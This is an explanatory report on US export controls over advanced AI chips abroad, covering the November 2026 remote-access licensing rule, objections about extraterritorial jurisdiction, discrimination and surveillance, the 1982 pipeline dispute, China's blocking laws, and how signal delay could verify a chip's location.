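# Objections to US monitoring of AI computing power abroad: discrimination, extraterritorial reach and surveillance

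## What US compute monitoring is and who objects to it

The United States controls exports of the most advanced AI chips and uses that control to find out where the chips go and who runs programs on them, including in data centres in other countries. The agency responsible is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls. China strongly objects to this monitoring. Governments, companies and commentators in South-East Asia also object, mostly more mildly. India was accusing supplier states of "technology denial" long before there were export controls on AI chips.

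### Chips, licences and the reach of US law

"Compute" is the computing power used to train and run AI models. Training a model means gradually adjusting billions or trillions of numbers inside it while it processes vast amounts of text or other data. Almost all of this work is multiplication and addition, and much of it can happen simultaneously, so developers use graphics processing units (GPUs) and similar chips, which carry out thousands of these operations in parallel.

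Training a leading AI model takes far more than one chip. The H100, which the American company Nvidia launched in 2022, can perform about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. A training run of 10^25 operations, a size that leading models had reached by 2023, would take one H100 about 320 years at that peak speed, and real systems run well below their peak. Ten thousand H100s wired together could in principle finish it in about twelve days. Algorithms and data also matter, but they are easy to copy. Chips are physical goods, and only a handful of suppliers provide them in these quantities, so a government can count them.

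US regulations measure a chip's power by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers processed. The H100's TPP is roughly 15,800 (990 times 16). In October 2023, BIS set the main threshold at 4,800.

American firms design most of the leading chips, but factories in Taiwan make them, so a law that covered only exports from the United States would miss many of them. The foreign direct product rule extends US export law to foreign-made goods produced with US technology. Advanced chip factories everywhere depend on American design software and machinery, so even a chip that has never been in the United States can need a US licence. The law also applies after a chip's first sale, both to a "reexport" from one foreign country to another and to a transfer between owners in the same country. Buyers have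 few good alternatives to American chips. FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026), a campaign document in favour of tighter controls, quotes a former US official's estimate that the best American AI chips are about five times as powerful as the best from China's Huawei.

An export licence is the government's permission for a particular transaction, and the government can attach conditions to it. Depending on the destination, officials may start from a presumption of denial or weigh each application on its merits. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips bound for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, subject to several conditions. An independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States. The recipient must screen its customers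 to keep out unauthorised remote users, meaning people who run programs on the chips over a network without possessing them. The applicant must also give the Bureau a list of remote users who are in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or whose parent company has its headquarters there.

### Monitoring and verification

Monitoring means that one state checks where chips are and who uses them, for its own purposes and under its own law. Verification means checking that the parties to an agreement are keeping it, using methods they have accepted.

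One form of monitoring is the end-use check, in which the exporting state checks whether a controlled item is where the buyer declared it to be, and in the use the buyer declared. A criminal case in New York involves one of these checks. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a press release on an indictment unsealed in March 2026, describes a South-East Asian company that ordered American servers, supposedly for itself, and sent them on to China in unmarked boxes. To hide that the servers were missing, the defendants allegedly filled storage sites with thousands of dummies, non-working replicas first meant for the manufacturer's own auditors. When the US Commerce Department later arranged an end-use check, one defendant and a broker who worked with the group but is not charged in the indictment prepared some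 of the same dummies for it, using a hair dryer to lift serial-number stickers and move them. Surveillance cameras recorded them doing this.

The standard examples of verification come from arms control. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to give up a whole class of missiles. American inspectors lived beside a missile plant at Votkinsk in Russia for thirteen years from 1988 and checked what left it. Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same at a plant in Magna, Utah.

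US monitoring and universal verification could use the same tools, such as inspectors reading serial numbers in a warehouse. They differ in whose rules the inspector applies and whether the inspector's own country must also open its warehouses. Universal verification would put every major AI state, including the United States, under one set of rules. No such system yet exists for compute.

### Four years of controls

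The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced the first broad controls on 7 October 2022 in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), which covered advanced chips, computers that contain them and some chipmaking equipment. The National Law Review's *BIS Implements New Chinese Supercomputer and Semiconductor Manufacturing Export Controls* (2022) also lists new foreign direct product rules among the changes. BIS widened the controls a year later. Since 17 November 2023, companies with headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo have needed a licence even for their offices elsewhere, as BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) repeated in May 2026. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a plan to license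 advanced chips worldwide by tiers of countries. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the plan, after protests from industry and US partners, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Throughout this period, a Chinese company could rent computing power abroad that it could not buy, because BIS had advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that supplying computing power over a network was not an export. The law firm Wiley sets out this history in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, narrows this gap and also requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil.

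### The American case

US officials base their case mainly on smuggling and military use. Their evidence of smuggling has now held up at least partly in court. The New York indictment alleges that the South-East Asian company bought about $2.5 billion of servers between 2024 and 2025, and that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. Headlines repeat the larger figure, but it counts purchases rather than servers alleged to have reached China. In October 2026 one defendant, the broker Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls, as reported in AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Wally Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, denies the charges, according to Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers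 to China*.

The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) describes another alleged scheme, with false paperwork and shipments through third countries. FDD Action cites a Financial Times report that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of Nvidia chips into China in three months of 2025. These figures don't give a total for smuggling, and the last is a newspaper's estimate, but they make it hard to argue that concern about diversion through third countries is a pretext.

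The hair-dryer episode suggests that inspectors who visit warehouses are fairly easy to fool. US critics accuse their government of monitoring too little. The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026) mentions reports that the Commerce Department ignored smuggling. House Democrats have asked whether Nvidia influenced the department's investigation of Megaspeed, a cloud company suspected of diverting chips, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats open probe into Nvidia influence on US Megaspeed investigation* (2026).

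The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has justified the rules on military grounds from the start. In 2022 it said that it wanted to restrict China's ability to buy or make "certain high-end chips used in military applications", as quoted in the law firm Thompson Hine's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule to Implement Additional Export Controls* (2022). BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) gave the same reason for widening the rules. The reasoning is plausible, since a chip that trains a chatbot can also process satellite images or help to design weapons, and outsiders can't easily see which it is doing. Public evidence about actual military users is weaker. In the New York case, prosecutors describe the buyers only as customers in China, while in the California case an FBI official alleges sales to the Chinese government.

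Controls on remote access then follow almost as a matter of consistency. If it is dangerous for a Chinese firm to own ten thousand chips in Shanghai, it is hard to see why the same firm should be free to rent them in Johor. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security, makes roughly this argument. "Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI.

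Defenders of the controls can also argue that nobody has a right to buy American chips, that a seller may set terms of sale, and that a customer who dislikes the terms can buy elsewhere. This argument is strong for new sales in which the buyer knows the terms, but weaker where the terms change after delivery. Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 rule can bind whoever holds a chip, whether or not that person took part in the original transaction. Moreover, the US government sets the terms, while the company selling the chips would often be glad to sell without them.

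### Four objections

Objectors tend to make several charges at once. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for the Chinese foreign ministry, responded to the November 2026 rule by accusing Washington of "long-arm jurisdiction", of interfering in China's trade with other countries and of suppressing its high-tech industries. It is useful to separate these charges because different changes would answer them. Equal rules for every state would end the complaint about inequality, but they would leave someone worried about spying no better off, and perhaps worse off if more states collected data. A chip that reported only which country it was in might ease the worry about spying, but it would not satisfy someone who thinks the whole purpose is to keep China behind.

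The objection that US law reaches too far comes mainly from China. In Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), China's commerce ministry describes this reach as arbitrary interference in business between Chinese firms and those of third countries. The strength of the objection depends on how slight a connection to the United States is enough for US law to apply. Requiring a foreign firm to get a licence to move a foreign-made chip between two foreign customers would support the objection, while the agreement of the country hosting the data centre would weaken it.

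The charge of spying also comes mainly from China, whose internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged tracking and remote shut-down functions in one of its chips. The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require advanced chips to have a means of location verification before export, so that the chip or its owner could show that it was still at its licensed location. The surveillance concern depends on which data leave the chip, who receives them, and whether anyone could make the chip send more. FDD Action points to a clause that bars the mechanism from affecting how the chip functions, which addresses the fear of remote shut-down but does little to address concerns about data. Customer lists raise the same concerns without any special hardware.

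In June 2026, a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry called for an end to "discriminatory measures against China", according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026). The rules explicitly treat buyers differently based on their country and their parent company's nationality, but whether those differences follow risk is an open question. The objection is stronger if countries with similar records of diversion are treated differently than if the lists match the evidence on smuggling.

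The last objection is that the controls are meant to hold other countries back. China makes this objection, and India has made a similar one for decades about nuclear and space technology. When Congress took up the Chip Security Act and two other bills in July 2026, the Chinese embassy told Washington to stop "blocking and hobbling Chinese companies", as Chow reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026). The objection's strength depends on whether the controls follow military danger or commercial rivalry, and American officials have sometimes weakened their own case. Announcing the California arrest, the head of the Justice Department's National Security Division promised to "protect the American advantage" in chips from "economic and military adversaries". On the other hand, the Trump administration has let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China, which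 suggests that the aim is not to deny China everything, though it also slightly weakens the argument that the danger is military.

The states that the November 2026 rule names have said much less than China. The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reports a request in Malaysia for guidance and support to help companies through the new licensing. In *Snap Insight*, a commentary from a consultancy in the region, Okun and Viterale (2026) worry that firms in Singapore and Malaysia are finding it harder to belong to both the American and the Chinese technology worlds. These complaints are about cost and being caught between the two countries, and they do not depend on any of the four charges. Ang's *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (2026) reports that Singapore's government said it was discussing the details with US authorities and does not condone companies using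 their ties to Singapore to get around other countries' laws. This response suggests that the government does not consider the American rule illegitimate.

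## US licensing power over data centres abroad and the charge of extraterritoriality

Under the November 2026 rule, a Japanese company may need the US government's permission before it rents out computers in Osaka to a firm from Singapore. China calls this "long-arm jurisdiction". Lawyers call it extraterritorial jurisdiction, which means applying one state's law to conduct in another. It is not unlawful in itself, and American antitrust law and European data protection law both apply to companies abroad, so whether this rule goes too far depends on its details.

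### What the November 2026 rule requires

The main new control in the Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips, or servers containing them, when the supplier has "knowledge" that they will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides a significant volume of computing power to certain customers. These customers are companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo (a list that includes China, Russia and Iran), and companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. Officials review applications case by case.

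As under the 2023 controls, the test applies to local subsidiaries. A company that a Shanghai group sets up in Singapore still counts as Chinese, even if it hires Singaporeans and pays Singaporean taxes.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) attached the licence requirement to the chips rather than to the rental of computing power, which let it keep part of its old advice that selling computing power over a network is not an export. As Wiley points out in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, the rule narrows the earlier position without wholly overturning it. The rule relies on the definition of an in-country transfer in US export law, which includes any change in an item's end use or end user within one foreign country, even if the item does not move. If a data centre begins to serve Chinese-owned customers on a large scale after its chips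 have arrived, whoever makes the transfer, such as the owner or operator, must get a licence.

The US export regulations define "knowledge" to include awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen. Officials may infer that awareness when a person consciously disregards known facts or deliberately avoids learning them, so an operator can't protect itself by not asking who owns a customer. The Bureau expects data centres, foreign chip factories and chip exporters to perform "robust due diligence", including on indirect ownership or control by people in the listed countries. The rule is therefore a means of monitoring as well as licensing, because companies abroad must collect customer information they might otherwise never have sought.

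A "significant volume" means more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, either in one data centre or across linked ones. Morrison Foerster explains that data centres are linked when a network lets them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Summaries differ on whether each customer is counted separately. Morrison Foerster refers to access by "companies", while Wiley refers to "an entity". Ten Chinese-owned firms with 100 H100s each in one building would exceed the threshold only if they were counted together.

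The rule also removes the *de minimis* exemption, under which US export law normally ignores controlled American content worth up to a quarter of a foreign-made product's value for most destinations. Morrison Foerster describes the new control as a "see-through" provision, because an American chip remains subject to it inside a foreign-made server, however small the chip's share of the server's value.

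Data centres that were already providing this much computing power to Chinese-owned customers have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November 2026, to get a licence. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, because the Bureau of Industry and Security does not think they pose the same threat.

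The Bureau also puts pressure on foreign governments. It says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and consider responding with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the US export control system. It may also put foreign companies involved in evasion on the Entity List, a US export blacklist.

### Eight hundred chips in Osaka

The H100 has a TPP of about 15,840, so roughly 760 H100s, or about 95 of the usual eight-chip servers, reach the threshold of 12,000,000. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so about 330 are enough.

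This is small by the standards of the largest developers. A customer with 760 H100s could match the training run of a leading 2023 model, at 10^25 operations, in about five months at peak speed, or about a year at a more typical 40% of peak. The AI Diffusion plan of January 2025 would have exempted shipments of up to 26,900,000 TPP (about 1,700 H100s) a year to a single buyer, according to the law firm Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*. That limit counted annual purchases, whereas the new threshold counts access, but the new threshold is low enough to affect companies that are not frontier AI developers.

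Suppose a Japanese company bought 2,000 H100s from a server maker in Taiwan in 2024 and installed them in Osaka. In December 2026 it agrees to rent 800 of them to the Singaporean subsidiary of a Shanghai firm. The rental totals 12,672,000 TPP, above the threshold, and the Japanese company knows or should know that the customer's ultimate parent is headquartered in China. The chips don't move, but their end use changes, and the Japanese company needs a US licence before the service starts. If it had begun the rental in October 2026, it would have until 17 February 2027 to get one.

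Small changes to the facts alter the result:

| What the Osaka company rents out | Aggregate TPP | Licence for remote access? |
|---|---|---|
| 800 H100s to the Chinese-owned firm | 12,672,000 | Yes |
| 700 H100s to the same firm | 11,088,000 | No |
| 400 in Osaka and 400 in Fukuoka, sites not linked | 6,336,000 at each | No |
| 400 in Osaka and 400 in Fukuoka, sites linked | 12,672,000 | Yes |
| 800 H100s to a German-owned firm | 12,672,000 | No |
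| 800 H100s to the Chinese-owned firm, only for an online shop's recommendations | 12,672,000 | No |

The seller, the operator and the customer are all foreign. A factory in Taiwan made the chips, which may never have been in the United States. The example uses Japan because it isn't one of the five countries for which the rule requires a separate licence on shipments.

### How a chip from Taiwan comes under US law

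US law covers those chips because of the foreign direct product rule. This rule concerns the American know-how and tools used to make a foreign product, while *de minimis* calculations concern the American parts inside it. The rule has several versions, each with two tests. First, the item must be a direct product of particular US technology or software, or come from a plant in which an essential piece of equipment is itself such a product. The second test concerns the item's destination or recipient.

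The United States first adopted such a rule in 1959, according to *Out of Control*, a comment in a University of Chicago law journal. Learn Export Compliance's *Understanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule* describes a single version before 2013, which was seldom applied and relevant only to reexports to Cold War adversaries. It then counts eight versions, four of them from 2022. The version for advanced computing now applies to destinations worldwide. Morrison Foerster calls it a "major development" that the Trump administration formally rescinded the AI Diffusion plan but kept this worldwide scope.

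Some of the goods that the rule covers have a much stronger American connection than others. An H100 has a fairly strong one, since an American company designed it and profits from its sale. If a Singaporean firm designs a chip and orders it from a factory in Taiwan, the only American connection may be the design software and some of the factory's machines. The November 2026 rule also tightens control over this sort of chip. US law presumes that certain advanced chips are for data centres, and the rule gives factories and packaging firms fewer ways to overcome that presumption when the designer comes from a country that needs a licence for AI chips.

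### Testing the rule against the grounds of jurisdiction

Prescriptive jurisdiction is a state's power to make rules for conduct, as opposed to its power to judge or arrest people. *Extraterritoriality's Empire*, an article on the limits of such lawmaking, quotes an influential restatement of American foreign relations law for the conventional view that a state may regulate abroad if it has a "genuine connection" with what it regulates. The recognised connections include territory, nationality and substantial effects at home, and states may also act against certain foreign threats to their security.

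The United States has clear territorial authority over a shipment from California, but much less over the Osaka rental, in which the contract, the machines and the service are all abroad. One could argue that the technology was exported from American territory and that conditions set there still apply to it, but this bases authority on the origin of the goods, which is a separate and disputed idea.

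Nationality gives the United States a basis for regulating American citizens and companies wherever they operate. The United States can bar Nvidia from selling to a particular customer, and it can bar an American cloud company from renting out chips in a data centre it owns in Osaka. Nationality provides no basis for regulating a Japanese operator, and it is an uncertain basis for regulating even the foreign subsidiary of an American company, because international law usually gives a company the nationality of the place where it is incorporated. The headquarters test doesn't help, because it identifies Chinese customers, whose nationality connects them to China rather than the United States.

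The effects principle allows a state to regulate conduct abroad that has substantial effects on its territory. Courts developed it largely in antitrust cases, where a cartel abroad raises prices at home. The Bureau of Industry and Security lists harms that advanced AI might support, including weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and "weaponized disinformation". Some of these would certainly have effects in the United States, but the conduct being regulated is several steps removed from them. The Japanese company rents out chips, the customer trains a model, and somebody may later use the model in an attack. A rule that waited for proof of the harm would come too late to prevent it, but the effects principle fits badly with conduct that is usually harmless, as these rentals are.

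That leaves the protective principle, under which a state may act against foreigners abroad who threaten its security or a few other vital interests. The standard examples are espionage, counterfeiting the state's currency and forging its official documents. *The Extraterritorial Reach of US Export Control Law* (2023) concludes that this principle can generally justify the foreign direct product rules, but adds that the United States should give better reasons for its decisions if it wants other states to accept them.

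This is probably the best American argument, and parts of the November 2026 rule fit it. The volume threshold, the exemption for recommender systems and the case-by-case review suggest an attempt to focus on dangerous uses. Other parts fit less well. The control applies equally to a Chinese-owned firm that develops translation software and one that works for the army, unless a licensing officer decides otherwise. The Bureau also justifies the control by "foreign policy interests", a much wider category than security. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), partly because it would help protect "America's lead in the AI race". If staying ahead in an industry counts as a vital security interest, the principle has almost no limit.

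US policy on sales to China further complicates the claim. Under licence conditions set in January 2026, total shipments of an approved chip to China and Macau can reach half of what the seller ships to customers in the United States (Federal Register, 2026). Nvidia's H200 is eligible for such a licence and has about the same TPP as the H100. It is hard to argue that 800 such chips in Osaka threaten a vital interest when the same government may license many thousands for Chinese buyers. A defender of the rule could answer that those sales require laboratory tests and customer screening, and that the rule merely puts rentals through a similar review. That would be a reason to require a licence, but not a reason for the United States rather than Japan to issue it.

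*New Global Corporate Regulatory Power* takes a more permissive view of jurisdiction, treating a company's entry into a market as a possible basis for it. It discusses the Biden administration's export controls alongside European laws that hold companies responsible for their conduct abroad. It also notes that customary international law, the unwritten law that arises from what states do and accept as binding, allows several states to regulate the same activity, even if their rules conflict. The European laws show that the United States is not alone in claiming wide jurisdiction. But a company that sells in Europe has chosen to do business there, whereas the Osaka operator has only bought a product with American origins.

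### Whether jurisdiction can follow goods

The remaining argument for the rule is that American technology stays under American law wherever it goes. Lawyers disagree about this. William Dodge's view of the matter would be a useful starting point for China's own lawyers, since the second part of his critique appears in

In *How to Criticize U.S. Extraterritorial Jurisdiction (Part II)*, published by Conflict of Laws, the American law professor Dodge names three cases in which US law applied abroad appears to violate customary international law. One is the use of foreign direct product rules against foreign companies. He also thinks China has argued its case poorly, because a Chinese foreign ministry report on long-arm jurisdiction relied on weak examples. One was the bribery prosecution of the French executive Frédéric Pierucci, which Dodge does not consider extraterritorial.

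Opponents of jurisdiction based on a product's origin argue that only people and companies have nationality, not objects. A Japanese buyer of an American car, for example, does not have to obey American speed limits. If origin were enough, every exporting country could regulate its products indefinitely, and a server with parts from a dozen countries would be subject to the laws of all twelve.

Supporters can point out that the United States has claimed control over reexports for more than seventy years, and that many states that export weapons forbid the buyer to pass them on without permission. But the buyer of weapons is usually a government that has promised in writing to comply, which weakens the comparison. Long practice can also create customary law only if other states accept it as lawful, and they have repeatedly protested against the US claims. Voetelink (2022), in *Limits on the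 Extraterritoriality*, calls the United States "without doubt" the most active state in claiming this kind of jurisdiction, which makes it hard to present the American position as general practice.

No court is likely to settle the question soon. *Out of Control* finds the expanding rule increasingly in tension with both international and domestic law, but considers it unlikely that companies will sue and win. Most have too much to lose. The United States can't send officers into a data centre in Osaka without Japan's agreement, but it can stop the operator from getting more chips. A state has much more freedom to refuse exports from its own territory than to regulate foreigners abroad. The threat of "future export restrictions" against existing services relies on this power to refuse exports. Washington could therefore achieve much of what it wants by blocking supply, even if the objectors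 are right about jurisdiction. The legal objection is strongest against fining or prosecuting foreigners and against controlling chips they already own.

### The pipeline dispute of 1982

America's allies made the same objection during the Cold War. After Poland's communist government imposed martial law in December 1981, the Reagan administration restricted American exports of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. Western European companies were then helping to build a pipeline for Siberian gas to Western Europe. In June 1982 the administration extended the restrictions to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to European firms that made equipment under American licences, including some with contracts already under way.

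Within weeks, de la Malene's *Motion for a Resolution* (1982) asked the European Parliament to debate the embargo urgently. On 12 August the European Community demanded that Washington withdraw the measures (European Commission, *EC Calls for Withdrawal of U.S. Pipeline Sanctions*, 1982). The European Communities' *Comments on the U.S. Regulations Concerning Trade with the U.S.S.R* (1982) called the American rules "sweeping extensions of US jurisdiction" and unlawful under international law. The Community argued that goods and technology have no nationality, and that their presence abroad gives their country of origin no authority over the people who hold them.

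Besides protesting, Britain forbade several companies to comply with the American rules, and France ordered the French subsidiary of an American company to deliver its compressors. The United States responded by cutting some of the firms off from American goods. In September 1982 a court in The Hague heard a case about Sensor Nederland, a subsidiary of an American company, which had refused to deliver equipment destined for the Soviet Union because of the embargo. The court considered the possible grounds for American jurisdiction, much as one might for the Osaka rental. It held that Sensor was Dutch because it was incorporated in the Netherlands, found that neither the protective principle nor the effects principle gave a sufficient basis for jurisdiction, and ordered Sensor to deliver. Reagan lifted the sanctions in November.

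The dispute shows that the objection is more than a Chinese talking point, but not that the November 2026 rule is unlawful. The administration had based the pipeline measures on the foreign policy section of its export law, and a gas pipeline is a less obvious threat than a computer that can help to design weapons. The United States therefore has a better claim to the protective principle now than it had then. But the pipeline rules at least concerned goods that companies were about to ship to the Soviet Union, while the Osaka chips stay in Japan.

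### China's blocking and anti-sanctions laws

China has so far answered the November 2026 rule mainly with words, though it has the legal means to do more. According to Xinhua, Guo Jiakun of the foreign ministry said on 17 November that Washington had "overstretched the concept of national security" and gone against understandings between the two governments, and he promised "necessary measures".

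In January 2021 China's commerce ministry issued blocking rules, which resemble a European Union law of 1996. They apply when a foreign law unjustifiably prevents Chinese people or companies from doing normal business with a third country. A Chinese company affected in this way must report it within 30 days. Officials then assess the foreign law and can issue an order that forbids compliance with it, though the ministry can grant exemptions. If someone complies without an exemption and causes a Chinese company a loss, that company can sue for damages in a Chinese court.

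The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of June 2021 goes further by letting the government freeze assets, refuse visas and ban transactions. It also forbids any organisation or individual to carry out or assist foreign states' discriminatory measures against Chinese citizens and organisations. In April 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, added Order No. 834, a regulation on supply-chain security. The order authorises legal action against companies that the authorities believe are harming Chinese supply chains, according to The Next Web's *China sharpens criticism of US chip-equipment bill as Trump arrives in Beijing* (2026).

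These laws could put the Osaka company in a difficult position. If it continues the rental without a licence, it risks American penalties and the loss of future chips. *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026) reports that Nvidia has already told customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits. If it ends the rental, the Shanghai firm may try to sue it in China, which is a real danger if the Osaka company has an office or assets there. The blocking laws make obeying the American rule riskier, mostly for companies from third countries, but they don't make the rule less valid in American courts. China's complaint about extraterritorial reach is also less persuasive because China has written export controls with a similar reach.

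### Whether the buyer's consent is enough

Defenders of the American position avoid the debate about goods and nationality by arguing that the buyer agreed to follow US rules. The Congressional Research Service (1982), the research arm of the US Congress, noted during the pipeline dispute that sales and licences of American technology abroad had required a contractual clause to this effect since the early 1950s. The buyer had to promise to follow US regulations when selling the technology, or products made with it, to third countries.

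A company that buys chips today knows the terms, but the Osaka company bought its chips in 2024, when BIS's old advice on rentals still applied. A promise to obey US export regulations might cover later amendments, depending on the contract's wording, and a buyer in this industry could hardly have expected the rules to stay the same. Even so, agreeing to rules that one side can rewrite is weak consent. Morrison Foerster adds that the new rule contains "contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centre projects with Chinese-owned users. As recently as May 2026, BIS told data centres that might have received chips without the necessary licence that they could keep using them until further notice, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* (2026).

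Later holders of the chips may not have agreed to any restrictions. If the Osaka company goes bankrupt and a local bank takes over its servers, the rule binds the bank too. The Shanghai firm's subsidiary is in a similar position, since its contract is with the Japanese company. One can reply that the restrictions pass with the chips, as a neighbour's right of way passes with a house. That reply needs support in Japanese law, because a right of way binds a new owner under the law of the place where the house stands.

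American law itself doesn't treat private consent as decisive when another state regulates. It restricts American companies from joining foreign boycotts of countries friendly to the United States, a policy that arose from the Arab League's boycott of Israel. The restriction applies even if a company has agreed by contract to take part.

A private buyer also cannot consent on behalf of the host state, which has a separate interest because it normally decides what companies on its territory may do. The host state can agree to American controls by treaty or adopt similar ones. Malaysia, for example, has required permits for exports of American AI chips since July 2025. Such cooperation is much better evidence of the state's consent than a clause in a sales contract.

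Japan may still agree to such rules only reluctantly. The MATCH Act, a bill on chipmaking equipment that had reached the full House of Representatives by May 2026, would give Japan and the Netherlands 150 days to bring their controls into line with American ones. If they didn't, The Next Web reports, the United States would apply its own controls through a wider foreign direct product rule. The bill would also stop allied companies from servicing certain machines already in Chinese factories. International law generally accepts agreements that states make under economic pressure, but not under the threat of force, so Japanese rules adopted before such a deadline would be valid. They would also remove most of the jurisdictional problem in Osaka, because the operator would be following Japanese law.

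## Chip location checks and the charge of surveillance

A Japanese licensing law could settle who has authority over the chips in Osaka, but the operator and its customers might still object to what the US government learns about them. China says the United States uses chip controls to spy. Testing that charge means tracing where the data goes from each of the four instruments that US officials use or want to use.

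| Instrument | Data collected | Who holds the data | When US officials see it | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden shipment trackers (in use) | Position of a box or server | US investigators | During the investigation | Routes, warehouses, middlemen |
| Customer reporting (in use) | Names, locations and owners of remote users | Sellers and data centres, and BIS for licensed sales | With a licence application, or on request | Who rents compute, and from whom |
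| End-use checks (in use) | Whatever an officer sees, hears or copies on site | BIS | Immediately | Size and layout of a site, the operator's business |
| Location verification (proposed) | A chip's identity and rough position | Probably chip companies, possibly the Commerce Department too | When a check fails, or on demand | Where a user's chips are, and how many |

### Trackers in the packaging

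In August 2025, two people with direct knowledge told Reuters that US authorities had secretly put location trackers in selected shipments of advanced chips that they considered at high risk of diversion to China. People in the server trade described trackers in shipments of Dell and Super Micro servers containing Nvidia and AMD chips. In one 2024 case, trackers were on the boxes, in the packaging and inside the servers. Dell said it was not aware of any such government initiative, and Nvidia said it did not install secret tracking devices in its products.

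US customs officers used this method as early as 1985, when they put a tracker in a crate of export-controlled equipment from Hughes Aircraft. Such a tracker gives its own position and doesn't need to communicate with the chips in a shipment, so it reveals nothing about what they compute. It does show investigators where the goods stop on the way, which helps them build a criminal case.

An honest buyer loses little privacy, since the device mostly shows that the servers arrived. The stronger objection concerns sovereignty. An American court order has no authority in Malaysia, and a tracker that keeps transmitting there lets American investigators gather evidence in the country, perhaps without telling the Malaysian government. Malaysia might well agree if asked, but asking would make the operation less secret.

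### What customer lists and site visits give away

A customer list reveals more about a company's business than a location tracker does, but neither the January 2026 conditions for chip sales to China nor the November 2026 rule requires disclosure of a customer's code or data.

Officials could still learn a good deal from just the customer's name, the number of chips and the length of the contract. Suppose the Osaka company applies for a licence to rent 800 H100s to the Shanghai firm's subsidiary for six months. At 40% of peak speed, those chips can perform about 5 x 10^24 operations in that time, or half the computation used to train a leading 2023 model. An analyst could therefore estimate the largest model the firm could train there, but would not know whether it was training a chatbot, a weather model or nothing at all.

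A list like this is also commercially valuable. It shows which firms are expanding and which data centres they trust, and it goes to a department whose other jobs include promoting American exports. In January 2024 the same department came closer to monitoring the computing work itself when it proposed requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help in cyberattacks.

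End-use checks are the most intrusive of the current tools. BIS posts export control officers at American embassies, and they or other officials visit the buyer and ask what the machines are for. An officer who walks through a data centre also sees its power supply, its cooling and perhaps other tenants' equipment.

The host state normally has to allow the visit, and in China the commerce ministry arranges it. But host states give this consent under some pressure. Since October 2022, if a foreign government blocks a check for 60 days, BIS can put the company on the Unverified List, which restricts what it can buy from the United States. After another 60 days, BIS can begin moving the company to the Entity List.

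There is little public evidence that BIS uses these visits for anything except export enforcement. But what inspectors record can be used for other purposes, and American intelligence exploited United Nations inspections in Iraq in the 1990s.

### How signal delay locates a chip

Location verification could work without a visit or a tracking device. In the version American policy groups discuss most, a trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. The signature shows which chip replied, and the server measures how long the exchange took.

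No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300,000 km a second, or 300 km in a millisecond. If the round trip takes 1 millisecond, the signal has travelled at most 300 km there and back, so the chip is within 150 km of the server. In general:

maximum distance = signal speed x round-trip time / 2

Light in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, so the estimate falls to about 100 km if the signal went by fibre. The real distance is usually shorter still, because cables bend and equipment takes time to respond.

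| Round trip | Limit at the speed of light | Limit through fibre |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 milliseconds | 75 km | 50 km |
| 1 millisecond | 150 km | 100 km |
| 5 milliseconds | 750 km | 500 km |
| 10 milliseconds | 1,500 km | 1,000 km |

If a landmark server in Singapore gets a chip's reply in 1 millisecond, the chip could be in Singapore, across the strait in the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru, or on the Indonesian island of Batam, but not in mainland China. Even Sanya, at the southern end of Hainan island, is nearly 2,000 km away, and a signal would need at least 13 milliseconds for the round trip. Using several landmark servers can narrow the area.

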